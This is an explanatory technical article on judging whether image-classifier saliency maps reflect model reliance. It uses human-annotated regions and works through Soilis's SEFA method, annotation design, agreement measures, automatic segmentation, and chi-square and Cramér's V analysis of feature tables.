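# Using human-annotated image regions to judge whether saliency maps reflect what a model relies on

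## Saliency maps, annotated regions and the meaning of reliance

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "ambulance" or "moving van". A saliency map is an array with one value per pixel, or per small patch of pixels, meant to show how much that part of the picture matters to one of those scores. People usually view it as a heatmap laid over the picture. Saliency maps remain among the most widely used tools for interpreting image classifiers, according to *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026). A heatmap doesn't name what it highlights, so to get from it to a claim like "the model uses the stripe", somebody has to draw a box or outline around part of the picture and name what is in it. The result is an annotated region, and the thing or property it names ("stripe", "orange", "long hair") is a feature.

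A classifier that separates ambulances from moving vans might rely on the coloured stripe along the side of the ambulance, or on something else. Soilis (2020), in his Delft University of Technology master's thesis, *Global Interpretation of Image Classification Models via SEmantic Feature Analysis (SEFA)*, chose this pair of classes from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The vehicles have similar colours and stand at similar angles, but differ in fine details such as stripes and emergency lights. His classifier was Inception-V3, a network already trained to choose among 1,000 ImageNet classes, including these two.

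"Something else" could be the lights, the shape of the body, the road, or the color orange wherever it occurs, with or without stripes. In *What do You Mean?*, the published version of the thesis's method, Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021) separate similar hypotheses about the cross painted on many ambulances: the cross may matter, an orange cross may matter more, or the model may have learned to respond to orange alone.

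### Four ways to compute the map

The simplest map is the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivate it with a linear classifier, whose score for class $c$ on image $I$ is $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$. There the size of each weight in $w_c$ measures how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one particular image $I_0$ a linear approximation holds:

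$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Each entry of $w$ is the rate at which the class score would change if one pixel value changed very slightly. A colour image has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), and Simonyan and colleagues use the largest magnitude of the three as that pixel's saliency. Taking the magnitude discards the sign, so a pixel on the stripe can have high saliency even if brightening it would lower the ambulance score. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map.

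Gradient maps tend to look speckled, with bright pixels scattered across the image for no visible reason. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspect the derivative itself. When they shifted an image by an amount of noise too small for a person to see, the classifier's answer stayed correct while the derivatives at a single pixel changed markedly. Their remedy is to average the gradient maps $M_c$ of $n$ copies of the image $x$, each with fresh random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$:

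$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many slightly noisy copies of one picture. Its developers got the best results with noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and they saw little further change beyond 50 copies. They judged both settings by eye because they had no ground truth for what a map should look like.

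Grad-CAM starts from a late layer of the network instead of from the pixels. In a convolutional network such a layer holds a stack of small grids $A^k$, called feature maps, each recording how strongly one learned pattern responds at each place in the picture. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, give each grid a weight, which is the gradient of the class score $y^c$ averaged over the grid's $Z$ cells. They then add up the weighted grids and set negative totals to zero, an operation called ReLU:

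$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Grad-CAM gives a coarse map of where the network detects patterns that raise the class score. Its resolution depends on the layer. For the VGG network the grid is 14 by 14, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a picture 224 pixels wide, and a thin stripe shares its cells with the panel around it. Selvaraju and colleagues had the same problem with a picture of a cat. The map located the animal but was too coarse to show why the network had answered "tiger cat". They could see the cat's stripes only after multiplying the map by a finer, pixel-level one.

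The fourth method, Integrated Gradients, addresses a defect of the gradient, which can be zero for a feature that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a one-input network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although reducing $x$ to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. If $x$ were the amount of orange on the ambulance, the gradient would give orange a saliency of zero whenever $x$ was above 1.

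Their method picks a baseline image $x'$, usually a black one, and accumulates gradients along the straight path from the baseline to the real image. For pixel value $i$ and model output $F$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the one-input example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the value is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, the full change in output. In general, the values over all pixels sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference in output between the image and the baseline. This property is called completeness. However, with a black baseline, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero for every black pixel, so a black tyre gets no saliency even if the model relies on it. Smilkov and colleagues raise the same objection to any map that multiplies gradients by pixel values, using the example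 of a black ball on a white background.

### Reliance

A model relies on a feature to the extent that its output would change if the feature were removed or altered and the rest of the image kept the same. For an image $x$ and an edited copy $x_{\text{alt}}$ the quantity of interest is

$$R = S_c(x) - S_c(x_{\text{alt}})$$

This definition of reliance is counterfactual. It compares the photograph with an imagined one of the same ambulance in the same street without its stripe, and it does not involve a saliency map. However, someone must specify how the stripe is altered. Painting it white to match the bodywork removes both its shape and its colour, while painting it grey leaves the shape. If the ambulance score fell after the first edit but not after the second, the model would rely on the stripe but not on its orange colour.

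Any edit also disturbs the picture, and the disturbance itself may cause some of the drop in score. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of classifiers for breast X-rays, allows for this by measuring reliance on a lesion as the drop in score when surrounding tissue replaces the lesion, minus the average drop for up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. The equivalent for the ambulance would be to fill in the stripe and then, separately, a few strips of the same shape on the road, the sky or the door.

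None of the four maps computes $R$. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to one pixel at a time, while removing the stripe changes many pixels by a large amount at once. Integrated Gradients handles a large change, but from the whole picture to a black one, so the values inside the stripe need not add up to the effect of removing the stripe.

An example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows how a saliency map can satisfy completeness and still miss a feature on which the output wholly depends. The output is the smaller of two inputs, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$. Shapley-Shubik, an older rule from economics, attributes half to each, and Sundararajan and colleagues regard a preference for either answer as somewhat subjective. If $x_1$ is the strength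 of the emergency lights and $x_2$ the strength of the stripe, in a model that requires both, then the stripe's saliency is zero, yet removing it takes the output from 1 to 0. Fading the stripe from 3 to 2 changes nothing, which is another reason to specify the edit.

A claim about reliance must also specify which model output it concerns. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) distinguish the question "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?", and note that most conventional saliency methods address only the first kind. The two kinds of question can have different answers for vehicles too. A large boxy body may raise the ambulance score and the moving-van score by the same amount. It would then affect the ambulance score but not the choice between the two classes, which depends on $S_{\text{ambulance}} - S_{\text{van}}$. Soilis's maps are gradients of one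 class's score. He compares ambulances with vans only later, when he compares annotations across images.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation matches what people would expect or find convincing. Faithfulness is the degree to which it matches what actually drives the model's output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) draws much the same distinction for language systems and warns against conflating the two. Its example is a program that learns from human-written explanations to explain another model's decisions. The program's explanations will sound right because people wrote the examples, but nothing ties them to how the other model made its decisions. When an explanation has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case.

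The same can happen with heatmaps. A method that always highlighted the most eye-catching object would do well on photographs of ambulances, even though it would produce the same maps for every classifier. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, sets a stricter standard, under which a faithful explanation identifies all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others. It also treats visual inspection as insufficient, citing tests by Adebayo and colleagues in which saliency methods could be insensitive to the model's parameters. This matters for SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues assessed partly by whether the highlights fell on the object of interest and stayed off the background. That criterion tests plausibility, because a faithful map of a classifier that used the road to recognise ambulances should fail it.

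Human-drawn boxes raise the same problem, because a box around the stripe marks where a person sees a stripe. High saliency inside the box may mean that the model relies on the stripe and the map is faithful, or that the saliency method tends to highlight sharp edges between colours, which a stripe has many of. Elisha and colleagues therefore list measures of overlap with annotated objects separately from measures of faithfulness.

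The mammography audit measures the model's reliance on the lesion separately from the saliency map's faithfulness. To test faithfulness, it checks whether removing the most salient pixels first lowers the score more than removing the least salient first. Researchers have no agreed way to establish faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, calls this an open validation problem, because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, and the proxies they use rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results.

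### From single maps to a table

A saliency map explains one output for one image. A stripe highlighted in one photograph of an ambulance may not be highlighted in others, or stripes on moving vans may be highlighted just as strongly. A claim about the model therefore needs many images of both classes. Averaging the maps pixel by pixel does not help because, as Soilis points out, learning that pixel 200 is salient in one picture and not in another reveals nothing about the model, since the pixel may lie on a stripe in the first and on sky in the second. Named features can be compared across images because "stripe" means roughly the same thing in every picture. An analyst can make a table with one row per image and one column per named feature, then check over a few hundred rows whether highlighted stripes go with the answer "ambulance". The analyst can also check combinations, such as a stripe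 together with a side window, which are hard to judge by looking through heatmaps one at a time.

Soilis built his thesis around such a table and called the method SEFA (SEmantic Feature Analysis). It takes a trained model and a random sample of images, and computes a SmoothGrad map for each image. Human annotators then box and name the highlighted parts, and a program turns their annotations into the table. Finally, SEFA uses statistical tests, rule mining or a decision tree to look for links in the table between features and the model's predicted labels.

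He required the maps to depend on the relation between images and labels and on the model's learned parameters, and to be the same for two networks that process images identically. To meet these requirements, he chose the plain gradient, based on other researchers' published tests, and added SmoothGrad to reduce the speckle. The requirements exclude maps that do not depend on the model, but they do not establish that a bright stripe has a large $R$. Also, anything the map fails to highlight never reaches the annotators.

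Balayn and colleagues presented the method at The Web Conference in 2021 as SECA (SEmantic Concept extraction and Analysis), noting that paid online crowd workers could serve as annotators. The thesis builds two tables. The presence table holds 1 where an annotator named the feature in that image and 0 elsewhere, and the numeric table replaces each 1 with the mean saliency inside the box. The paper uses only the presence table and leaves weighted values to future work, so the thesis is the better source on how those values behave.

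## Drawing and naming the regions

Every entry in Soilis's two tables comes from a box that somebody drew and named. Given different instructions, the same person would have produced a different table from the same photographs, classifier and saliency maps.

### What to mark

The coarsest option is to mark whole objects. An outline around the ambulance lets an analyst check whether saliency falls on the vehicle or on the street, but not whether it falls on the stripe or the lights. To distinguish those, annotators have to mark parts and attributes. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) collected both kinds of annotation for RIVAL10, a dataset of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes such as truck, ship and deer. Each photograph comes with outlines of the object and of whichever of 18 listed attributes it shows.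 Some attributes are parts (wheels, horns, wings) and others are properties (metallic, wet, patterned). A linear classifier given only the presence or absence of each attribute named the right class for 93.3 per cent of test images. So the attributes carry enough information to tell the classes apart, although an image classifier may still use something else.

Annotators can also mark what they consider important. Mohseni and Ragan (2018), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, gave ten people 100 ImageNet photographs on a tablet and asked them to outline the area most important for recognising the object, or the portion without which they could not recognise it. Adding up the ten outlines weights each pixel by how many people included it. The resulting map is a reasonable standard for plausibility because it records what people think matters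 for recognition, but it contains no information about any classifier.

SEFA's annotators mark parts and attributes, but only where the heatmap is bright.

### Before or after seeing the heatmap

In SEFA the annotator sees the photograph next to a copy overlaid with the heatmap at 50 per cent opacity. Soilis chose that level by eye, and kept the plain photograph in view because the overlay can hide a feature's real colour. Lee, Payani and Chau (2024) had the same problem in *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations*, where they showed people heatmaps and asked a single question, such as whether the strong highlight was mainly on the bird. In a pilot, red colouring hid the contents of the picture, while a version that varied opacity instead was hard to read where the highlighted area was white, so for two of their three datasets they showed both versions beside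 the original.

Balayn and colleagues point out that annotating whole images would take more effort than working from the heatmap and could bring in features unrelated to the model's behaviour. The second point assumes that the heatmap is faithful, because annotators never box features that it misses.

A missing entry is also ambiguous. The photograph may have no stripe, it may have one that the map did not highlight, or the annotator may have overlooked a highlighted one. Suppose that 80 of 100 ambulance photographs and 40 of 100 van photographs show a stripe, and that the map highlights the stripe in 30 of the ambulance photographs and 15 of the van photographs. Heatmap-first annotation records 30 stripes for ambulances and 15 for vans, which looks like a preference for stripes on ambulances. Image-first annotation records 80 and 40, and the analyst can then work out that the map highlights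 37.5 per cent of stripes in both classes, so the difference arose only because more of the ambulance photographs show a stripe.

Box saliency has a related limitation. If annotators box only bright areas, the scores can be used to rank highlighted features but not to show that a feature went unhighlighted. Annotators also judge what counts as "bright" by colour, without a fixed cut-off. Soilis's feedback questionnaire asked whether people had found it difficult to decide which orange, red and yellow areas to annotate.

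Image-first regions don't depend on any map, so they can be reused with a second classifier or saliency method, and in experiments that alter the region. Mohseni and Ragan prefer this order, arguing that reviewing an existing explanation may bias the reviewer and that the resulting judgements apply only to the explanations reviewed. The drawback is that someone has to decide in advance what to look for, and may leave out something a heatmap would have drawn attention to, such as a patch of road. An analyst can get some of the benefits of both approaches by using heatmaps on one set of photographs to list features, then having people mark those features on new photographs without seeing heatmaps.

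In *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, Bianchi, Campi and colleagues select regions without annotators. Their program crops patches from where the network's feature maps are most active and groups similar patches. They want to avoid the confirmation bias that can come with hand-picked concepts. The groups have no names, so a person still has to look at the patches and decide what they have in common.

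### Boxes and outlines

Balayn and colleagues used boxes because crowd workers find them easier and faster to draw than curves. The shape hardly matters for the presence table, which contains only the region's name, but it does matter when someone averages the saliency inside the region. For example, a stripe on a vehicle that is 200 pixels long, 10 pixels wide and tilted 20 degrees from the horizontal fills about 13 per cent of the smallest upright box that contains it. The box's mean also includes saliency from the other 87 per cent, which is door panel, window or road.

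Outlines remove most of this background. RIVAL10's annotators drew polygons, using several when a feature had several parts. Outlines introduce small errors at the edges, which Mohseni and Ragan reduced by trimming each drawing to an exact contour.

Neither shape can separate a thing from its properties. On an orange stripe, the labels "orange" and "stripe" cover the same pixels, so any number computed from the region is the same for both. Distinguishing the two requires other photographs, with orange lettering or blue stripes.

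### Free text or a fixed list

The SEFA form has two text fields for each box. The first takes the "element", a single noun such as "hair". The second takes its attributes, separated by commas, such as "black, short". The submit button stays disabled until the annotator has drawn at least one box and filled in both fields. Soilis considered offering a list of options but decided it would steer the annotators, miss things he had not thought of, and need rewriting for every dataset.

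Before free text can be counted, SEFA strips spaces, converts everything to lower case and runs a spellchecker. The analyst then merges synonyms by hand, for instance by telling the program to treat "cap" as "hat". If several crowd workers have annotated the same image, SEFA keeps an element or attribute only if at least 50 per cent of them gave it. With three workers, at least two must give the same term, so if one writes "caudal fin" and the other two write "fin", SEFA drops the more precise term.

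SECA, the published version, automates the merging. It represents each term by a word embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words used in similar contexts, and groups terms with similar embeddings into clusters (125 in the crowd experiment). Each cluster is named after its most central term. "Tooth" and "teeth" ended up together, as did "belly" and "stomach". But the embeddings don't depend on the picture, and a lobster's antenna ended up in a cluster of words about network equipment. "Hand", "fingers" and "thumb" also merged, which loses information if the classifier responds to only one of them.

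A fixed list of attributes avoids the merging problem. RIVAL10's annotators checked each photograph against the same 18 attributes, so a 0 means somebody looked for the attribute and did not find it. However, the annotations cannot include anything outside the list. For example, the list has no entry for emergency lights, and a stripe would count at most as "patterned".

With either approach, someone has to decide how specific the names should be. Balayn and colleagues tested three levels on a classifier of lobsters, sharks and tench (a freshwater fish that mostly appears in ImageNet in an angler's hands). They measured how strongly each feature was associated with the predicted class using Cramér's V, a statistic for categorical variables that runs from 0 to 1. At the coarsest level, every part of the animal takes the class name and everything else is "background". "Lobster" scored 0.95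 at this level, which shows little more than that some part of the lobster is usually highlighted in pictures the classifier calls lobster. At the middle level, the lobster's claw scored 0.85, blue water 0.75 and human body parts 0.63. At the finest level, the body part most associated with tench was the face.

The level of detail can change which feature scores highest. At the middle level, the separate shark parts scored about 0.65 or less, below the background features at 0.74. Combined into a single "shark" feature, they scored 0.83. An analyst with only the separate parts might conclude that the classifier depends mainly on the sea. Balayn and colleagues recommend labelling finely and combining labels afterwards. This order matters because coarse labels can't be split later. Merging shades of colour, by contrast, did not meaningfully change the researchers' interpretations.

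### Who annotates, and what they know

Soilis first tried the form on ten people, five of them with a computer science background, using 20 photographs of pedestrians from a gender-classification task. The participants found the instructions clear but had trouble thinking of suitable words, especially attributes, and some asked for suggestions. He added examples of attributes and harder sample annotations. The pilot produced an average completion time and written comments, but no measure of how much the participants agreed.

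Soilis and the doctoral student who supervised him annotated the images for the main experiments, with one annotator per dataset. Before each task, they agreed on which features to annotate, how finely, and under what names. Soilis acknowledges that using one annotator per task brings that person's biases into the study. He defends the choice by arguing that several annotators would introduce ambiguity and that crowd workers might miss features. A single annotator does give more consistent labels, but the photographs are still ambiguous, and nobody can measure that ambiguity with only one set of labels.

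The arrangement also undid much of the form's blinding. The form leaves out the predicted class, the classifier's confidence and the purpose of the task, because people who knew that the system predicted gender might look only at gender-related parts of the image. Soilis and his supervisor knew all the tasks. They also annotated datasets that the project had deliberately biased, so they knew which features the method should find. Someone who expects a planted feature is more likely to notice it and box it when the highlight is faint.

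Hiding the predicted class from annotators is easy and helps mainly when the prediction is wrong. An annotator who knew that the classifier had called the ambulance a moving van might look for van-like features. When the prediction is right, hiding it achieves little, since anyone can see that the picture shows an ambulance. Hiding the hypothesis matters more, and it requires annotators from outside the project.

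Balayn and colleagues recruited crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and assigned three workers to each batch of ten images. A batch took 28 minutes on average. Most workers who finished in under 15 minutes marked only one or two simple areas per image, while slower workers averaged 2.8. The researchers ran the full analysis on the crowd's labels and again on their own, then compared the features that each analysis found to be significantly associated with the predicted class. In the table, precision is the share of the crowd's features that matched one of the researchers' features, and recall is the share of the researchers' features that the analysis of the crowd's labels also found.

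| Level of the trained annotators' labels | Precision | Recall | Mean error in Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Medium | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Coarse | 0.57 | 1.0 | 0.40 |

They attribute most of the mismatch to vocabulary. They had written "shellfish" and "sauce", while the crowd wrote "oyster", "shrimp", "soup" and "liquid", and the term-matching program often failed to connect them. The crowd was sometimes more precise, distinguishing caudal from dorsal fins where they had written only "fin". The error in the last column grows partly because they coarsened their own labels but not the crowd's.

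The explanation is plausible, and the crowd found the main expected background features: water for sharks, plates for lobsters, and grass and trees for tench. But Balayn and colleagues give no figures with the vocabulary mismatches removed, so their conclusion that the crowd's interpretations are of "similar correctness" rests on examples. An error of 0.18 is also large, given that they treat features scoring below 0.2 as possibly irrelevant.

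### Measuring agreement

Two annotators can disagree about whether a feature is there or about where it is. For presence, the raw percentage of agreement is misleading when a feature is rare. Suppose two people each mark emergency lights in 10 of 100 photographs, and only five of those photographs are the same. They agree on 90 photographs, five with lights and 85 without, yet each confirms only half of what the other found. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

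$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.90, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if two people each marked 10 per cent of photographs at random, $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.82$. Kappa is then 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The usual measure for location is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. Small offsets lower IoU more for thin features. If one person's box sits three pixels lower than another's, two boxes 100 pixels tall still have an IoU of 0.94, but two boxes around a stripe 10 pixels tall have an IoU of 0.54. A single threshold for all features would therefore reject careful drawings of stripes while accepting careless drawings of vans.

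Moayeri and colleagues checked their workers against known answers. To qualify, a worker had to label 20 images with precision and recall of at least 0.75, then draw five outlines with an average IoU of at least 0.7. About 5 per cent of the images in the main task were hidden checks, on which workers averaged a precision of 0.81, a recall of 0.84 and an IoU of 0.745. In a second pass, workers outlined each attribute marked in the first, which gave a chance to remove false positives.

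This kind of check needs known answers, and Soilis decided against it for SEFA because there is no agreed ground truth for what a highlighted area shows. He suggested showing a worker the same image twice instead, which measures whether the worker is consistent but not whether others would agree. Lee and colleagues asked two people about each heatmap and discarded it if their answers differed. That gives cleaner labels, but the number discarded is worth reporting because it shows how often people disagreed about what a map highlights.

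### Automatic annotation

In 2020 Soilis tested whether software could replace the annotators. He ran DeepLabV3, a network that assigns every pixel to one of a fixed set of categories, on his own images. For one photograph of an ambulance, it returned "building, road, car, bus, van". Balayn and colleagues show an ambulance segmented as a single region labelled "bus", and pedestrians labelled "person" with no separate region for their hair. The network gave no attributes, so both projects kept human annotators.

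*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) presents a model from Meta that takes a short noun phrase, such as "striped cat", and outlines everything in the picture that fits it. The model's score out of 100 combines how well it decides whether the named thing is present and how well it outlines it. SAM 3 scored 54.1, against an estimated 72.8 for people. The best earlier system tested on the same photographs scored 24.6, and Gemini 2.5, a general-purpose model that Google has since replaced, scored 13.0. When other AI models checked SAM 3's output, its score rose to 62.3.

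Three people annotated each phrase, and they rarely disagreed about whether a thing was in the picture, scoring 0.94 on presence alone, where 1 is perfect. SAM 3 scored 0.82. People's outlines matched less well, at 77 out of 100, partly because a phrase can leave the boundary unclear. For example, "mirror" may or may not include the frame. A presence table requires only judging whether a thing is in the picture, while box saliency also requires outlining it.

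Small parts and specialist terms remain difficult. *Eye image segmentation using visual and concept prompts* (2026) reports that SAM 3 returned nothing for "iris" and "sclera", and suggests that further training might fix this. In *A Dataset and Benchmark for End-of-Life Desktop Disassembly* (2026), SAM 3 scored 33.8 out of 100 for screws and 17.4 for connectors, even after further training on images of old computer parts. *PartConcepts* (2026) describes a system built for parts, which can tell a "left lower arm" from a "right upper arm". Its overlap score was 54.7, compared with 34.3 and 38.5 for two earlier methods. An emergency light on a distant ambulance is a small part, like a screw, so these lower scores are a better guide to what an analyst should expect than scores for whole objects such as a striped cat.

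Some uses can tolerate rough regions. *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (2026) uses SAM 3 to locate named concepts, and replacing SAM 3 with Grounded SAM reduced performance only slightly.

Someone still has to supply the phrases for a phrase-driven model. A vision-language model can supply them by captioning the images, but this brings back the problems of free text. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) used captions from two such models to decide which attributes each image showed, across six labelled datasets. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.43 for BLIP-2 and 0.58 for LLaVA-NeXT. Captions often used a general word, such as "pattern" for a dotted pattern. The paper's own method scored 0.72. It used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down an image model's internal values into many separate units, each of which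 tends to respond to one recognisable thing. Finding the unit that best matched each attribute still required human-labelled examples. BLIP-2 and LLaVA-NeXT are also several years old, so their scores probably understate what current models can do.

For large, common features, software can now do much of the image-first annotation that was too expensive in 2020, leaving people to choose the phrases and check the small parts. The remaining errors may be more common in some classes than in others. Carion and colleagues designed SAM 3 to use context from the whole picture when deciding whether a thing is present, so it could report emergency lights because the rest of the vehicle looks like an ambulance. When they trained test versions on phrases for absent things that were easy to mistake for something in the picture, the presence score rose from 0.44 to 0.68, so false reports had been a serious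 problem. If false reports of lights are more common on ambulances than on vans, they will look like an association between lights and the class "ambulance". An analyst can test for this by having people label a random sample of each class and comparing the software's error rates on the two.

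## Building the table of which features are present

After annotation, each photograph has a list of names, such as "stripe, orange; window, black". The presence table turns these lists into 1s and 0s that an analyst can count, next to a column for the label the model predicted.

### Rows and columns

This invented table describes five photographs:

| Image | Predicted label | stripe | orange | orange-stripe | window | stripe AND window | NOT stripe |
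|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ambulance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | ambulance | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | moving van | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | moving van | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | ambulance | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

"Stripe" and "window" are elements, which are the nouns from the annotation form, and "orange" is an attribute. "Orange-stripe" is an element-attribute pair, which gets a 1 only if both words describe the same box. Image 2 shows a blue stripe and orange lettering, so it has a 1 for "stripe" and for "orange" but a 0 for the pair. "Stripe AND window" gets a 1 if both features appear anywhere in the image, and "NOT stripe" swaps the 1s and 0s in the stripe column.

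Image 5 shows a moving van with a red stripe, which the model misclassified as an ambulance. The table lists the model's prediction because the aim is to describe the model. Soilis's gender classifier was right for only 76 per cent of test images, so replacing its predictions with the correct labels would change about a quarter of the rows. The statistics would then describe how photographs of men and women differ, regardless of what the classifier predicted.

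The number of columns grows quickly as features are combined. The gender photographs produced 68 to 78 distinct elements and attributes, depending on the sample. Adding pairs and two-way AND combinations brought the table to 1,265 columns, and adding NOT brought it to 3,932. Soilis found many of the NOT columns useless, such as "NOT hair AND NOT road", and recommends them only when the question is about absence. Balayn and colleagues keep the number down by testing single features first, then building AND and NOT columns only from those associated with the label. However, a combination can matter even when neither part does by itself, and this procedure would never test it.

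### Chi-square and Cramér's V

Soilis reports that annotators marked long hair in 51 per cent of the images that the classifier labelled female and 5 per cent of those it labelled male, in a sample of 300. If the sample split evenly between the two labels, which is an assumption, the counts were about 76 of 150 and 8 of 150. The numbers in brackets are the counts to expect if long hair and the predicted label were unrelated, so that the 84 images with long hair divided equally:

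| | Predicted female | Predicted male | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long hair marked | 76 (42) | 8 (42) | 84 |
| Long hair not marked | 74 (108) | 142 (108) | 216 |
| Total | 150 | 150 | 300 |

The chi-square statistic adds up the squared differences between observed counts $O_i$ and expected counts $E_i$, each divided by the expected count. Every cell here is off by 34:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i} = \frac{34^2}{42} + \frac{34^2}{42} + \frac{34^2}{108} + \frac{34^2}{108} \approx 76.5$$

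For a table with two rows and two columns, chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5 per cent of the time. Soilis keeps only features with values above 3.84, which matches the usual requirement of a p-value below 0.05.

Chi-square is a poor measure of strength because it grows with the sample. Doubling every count in the table would double it to 153, although the percentages would be the same. Cramér's V corrects for this:

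$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N \cdot \min(r-1,\, c-1)}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of images, $r$ is the number of possible labels, and $c$ is the number of values a feature can take, which is always two. For long hair, $V = \sqrt{76.5/300} \approx 0.50$, the same as Soilis's figure.

V has no sign, so an analyst has to look at the percentages to see which class a feature goes with. A NOT column on its own always has the same V as the original column, because negation only swaps the two rows of counts, so NOT adds information only when the negated feature is combined with others.

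V also depends on how common a feature is. For two classes of equal size, where the feature appears in a share $p_1$ of one class, $p_2$ of the other and $\bar{p}$ of all images, the formula reduces to

$$V = \frac{|p_1 - p_2|}{2\sqrt{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}}$$

A rare feature cannot score highly even if it appears in only one class. Annotators marked grey windows in 9 per cent of ambulances and no vans, which gave a V of 0.19, just under the 0.2 cutoff below which Soilis discards features. The classifier might still respond strongly to a grey window whenever there is one, so a low V can mean either a weak connection or an uncommon feature.

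Combinations of features need to be compared with their parts. "Stripe AND vehicle side" has a V of 0.40 and goes with ambulances, while "vehicle side AND vehicle underside" has a V of 0.27 and goes with vans. Soilis presents this as a finding that single-feature methods would miss, because the side of the vehicle goes with a different class depending on what else the map highlights. But "stripe" alone has a V of 0.49, and "vehicle underside" alone has a V of 0.30. Adding the side lowered both values, so the simpler explanation is that stripes go with ambulances and undersides with vans.

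### The two meanings of 0

With heatmap-first annotation, a 0 under "stripe" covers both a missing stripe and one that the saliency map did not highlight. Leaving aside annotators' mistakes, the share of 1s in a class $c$ is a product of two quantities:

$$P(1 \mid c) = P(\text{shown} \mid c) \times P(\text{highlighted} \mid \text{shown}, c)$$

A difference between the classes in either quantity creates an association. In the earlier example, the map highlights stripes in 30 of 100 ambulance photographs and 15 of 100 van photographs, which gives a chi-square of 6.5 and a V of 0.18. The association is statistically significant even though the map highlights the same share of stripes in both classes.

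The reverse can also happen. In one of Soilis's tests with planted time stamps, every image contained a date, yet "day" had a V of 0.24 because the maps for one class often did not highlight it.

The same ambiguity affects NOT. A 1 under "NOT stripe" can mean either that the vehicle has no stripe or that the map didn't highlight its stripe, so a high V for that column doesn't show that the classifier responds to a missing stripe. Annotators can resolve this by first annotating whole images and then recording which features the map highlights. Each entry can then take one of three values (absent, present but not highlighted, highlighted), and the analyst can test presence and highlighting separately.

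### Why association is not reliance

Reliance concerns what the model would output if the picture were changed, but the table contains only unaltered photographs. Suppose two classifiers give the same answers on all 300 photographs, one by using stripes and the other emergency lights. If annotators marked every visible feature, the two presence tables would be identical, and so would every V. With heatmap-first annotation, the tables could differ only to the extent that the saliency maps did, and the difference would be informative only if the maps were faithful.

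Features that occur together cause most of the problems. In the gender task, "ear" and "neck" were associated with the label "male", with V values of 0.24 and 0.21. Soilis points out that long hair usually hides both features in the photographs of women. A classifier that used only hair length could therefore produce the same association if its maps also highlighted the skin next to short hair. Balayn and colleagues saw this kind of spillover in an experiment with planted text, where "coat" reached a V of 0.19 because the text was next to it.

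Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, separate two hypotheses that an analyst can test. Let $\hat{Y}$ be the model's output for a class and $Z_j$ the amount of concept $j$ in an image. The symbol $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of", and $Z_{-j}$ stands for all the other concepts on the list:

$$\hat{Y} \perp Z_j \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat{Y} \perp Z_j \mid Z_{-j}$$

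Rejecting the hypothesis on the left shows that the output is associated with the concept, and rejecting the one on the right shows that the association remains after accounting for the other concepts. Their example is a stick in pictures of dogs. The stick may be associated with the answer "dog" but add no information about it once an analyst knows whether the picture shows a tail and paws.

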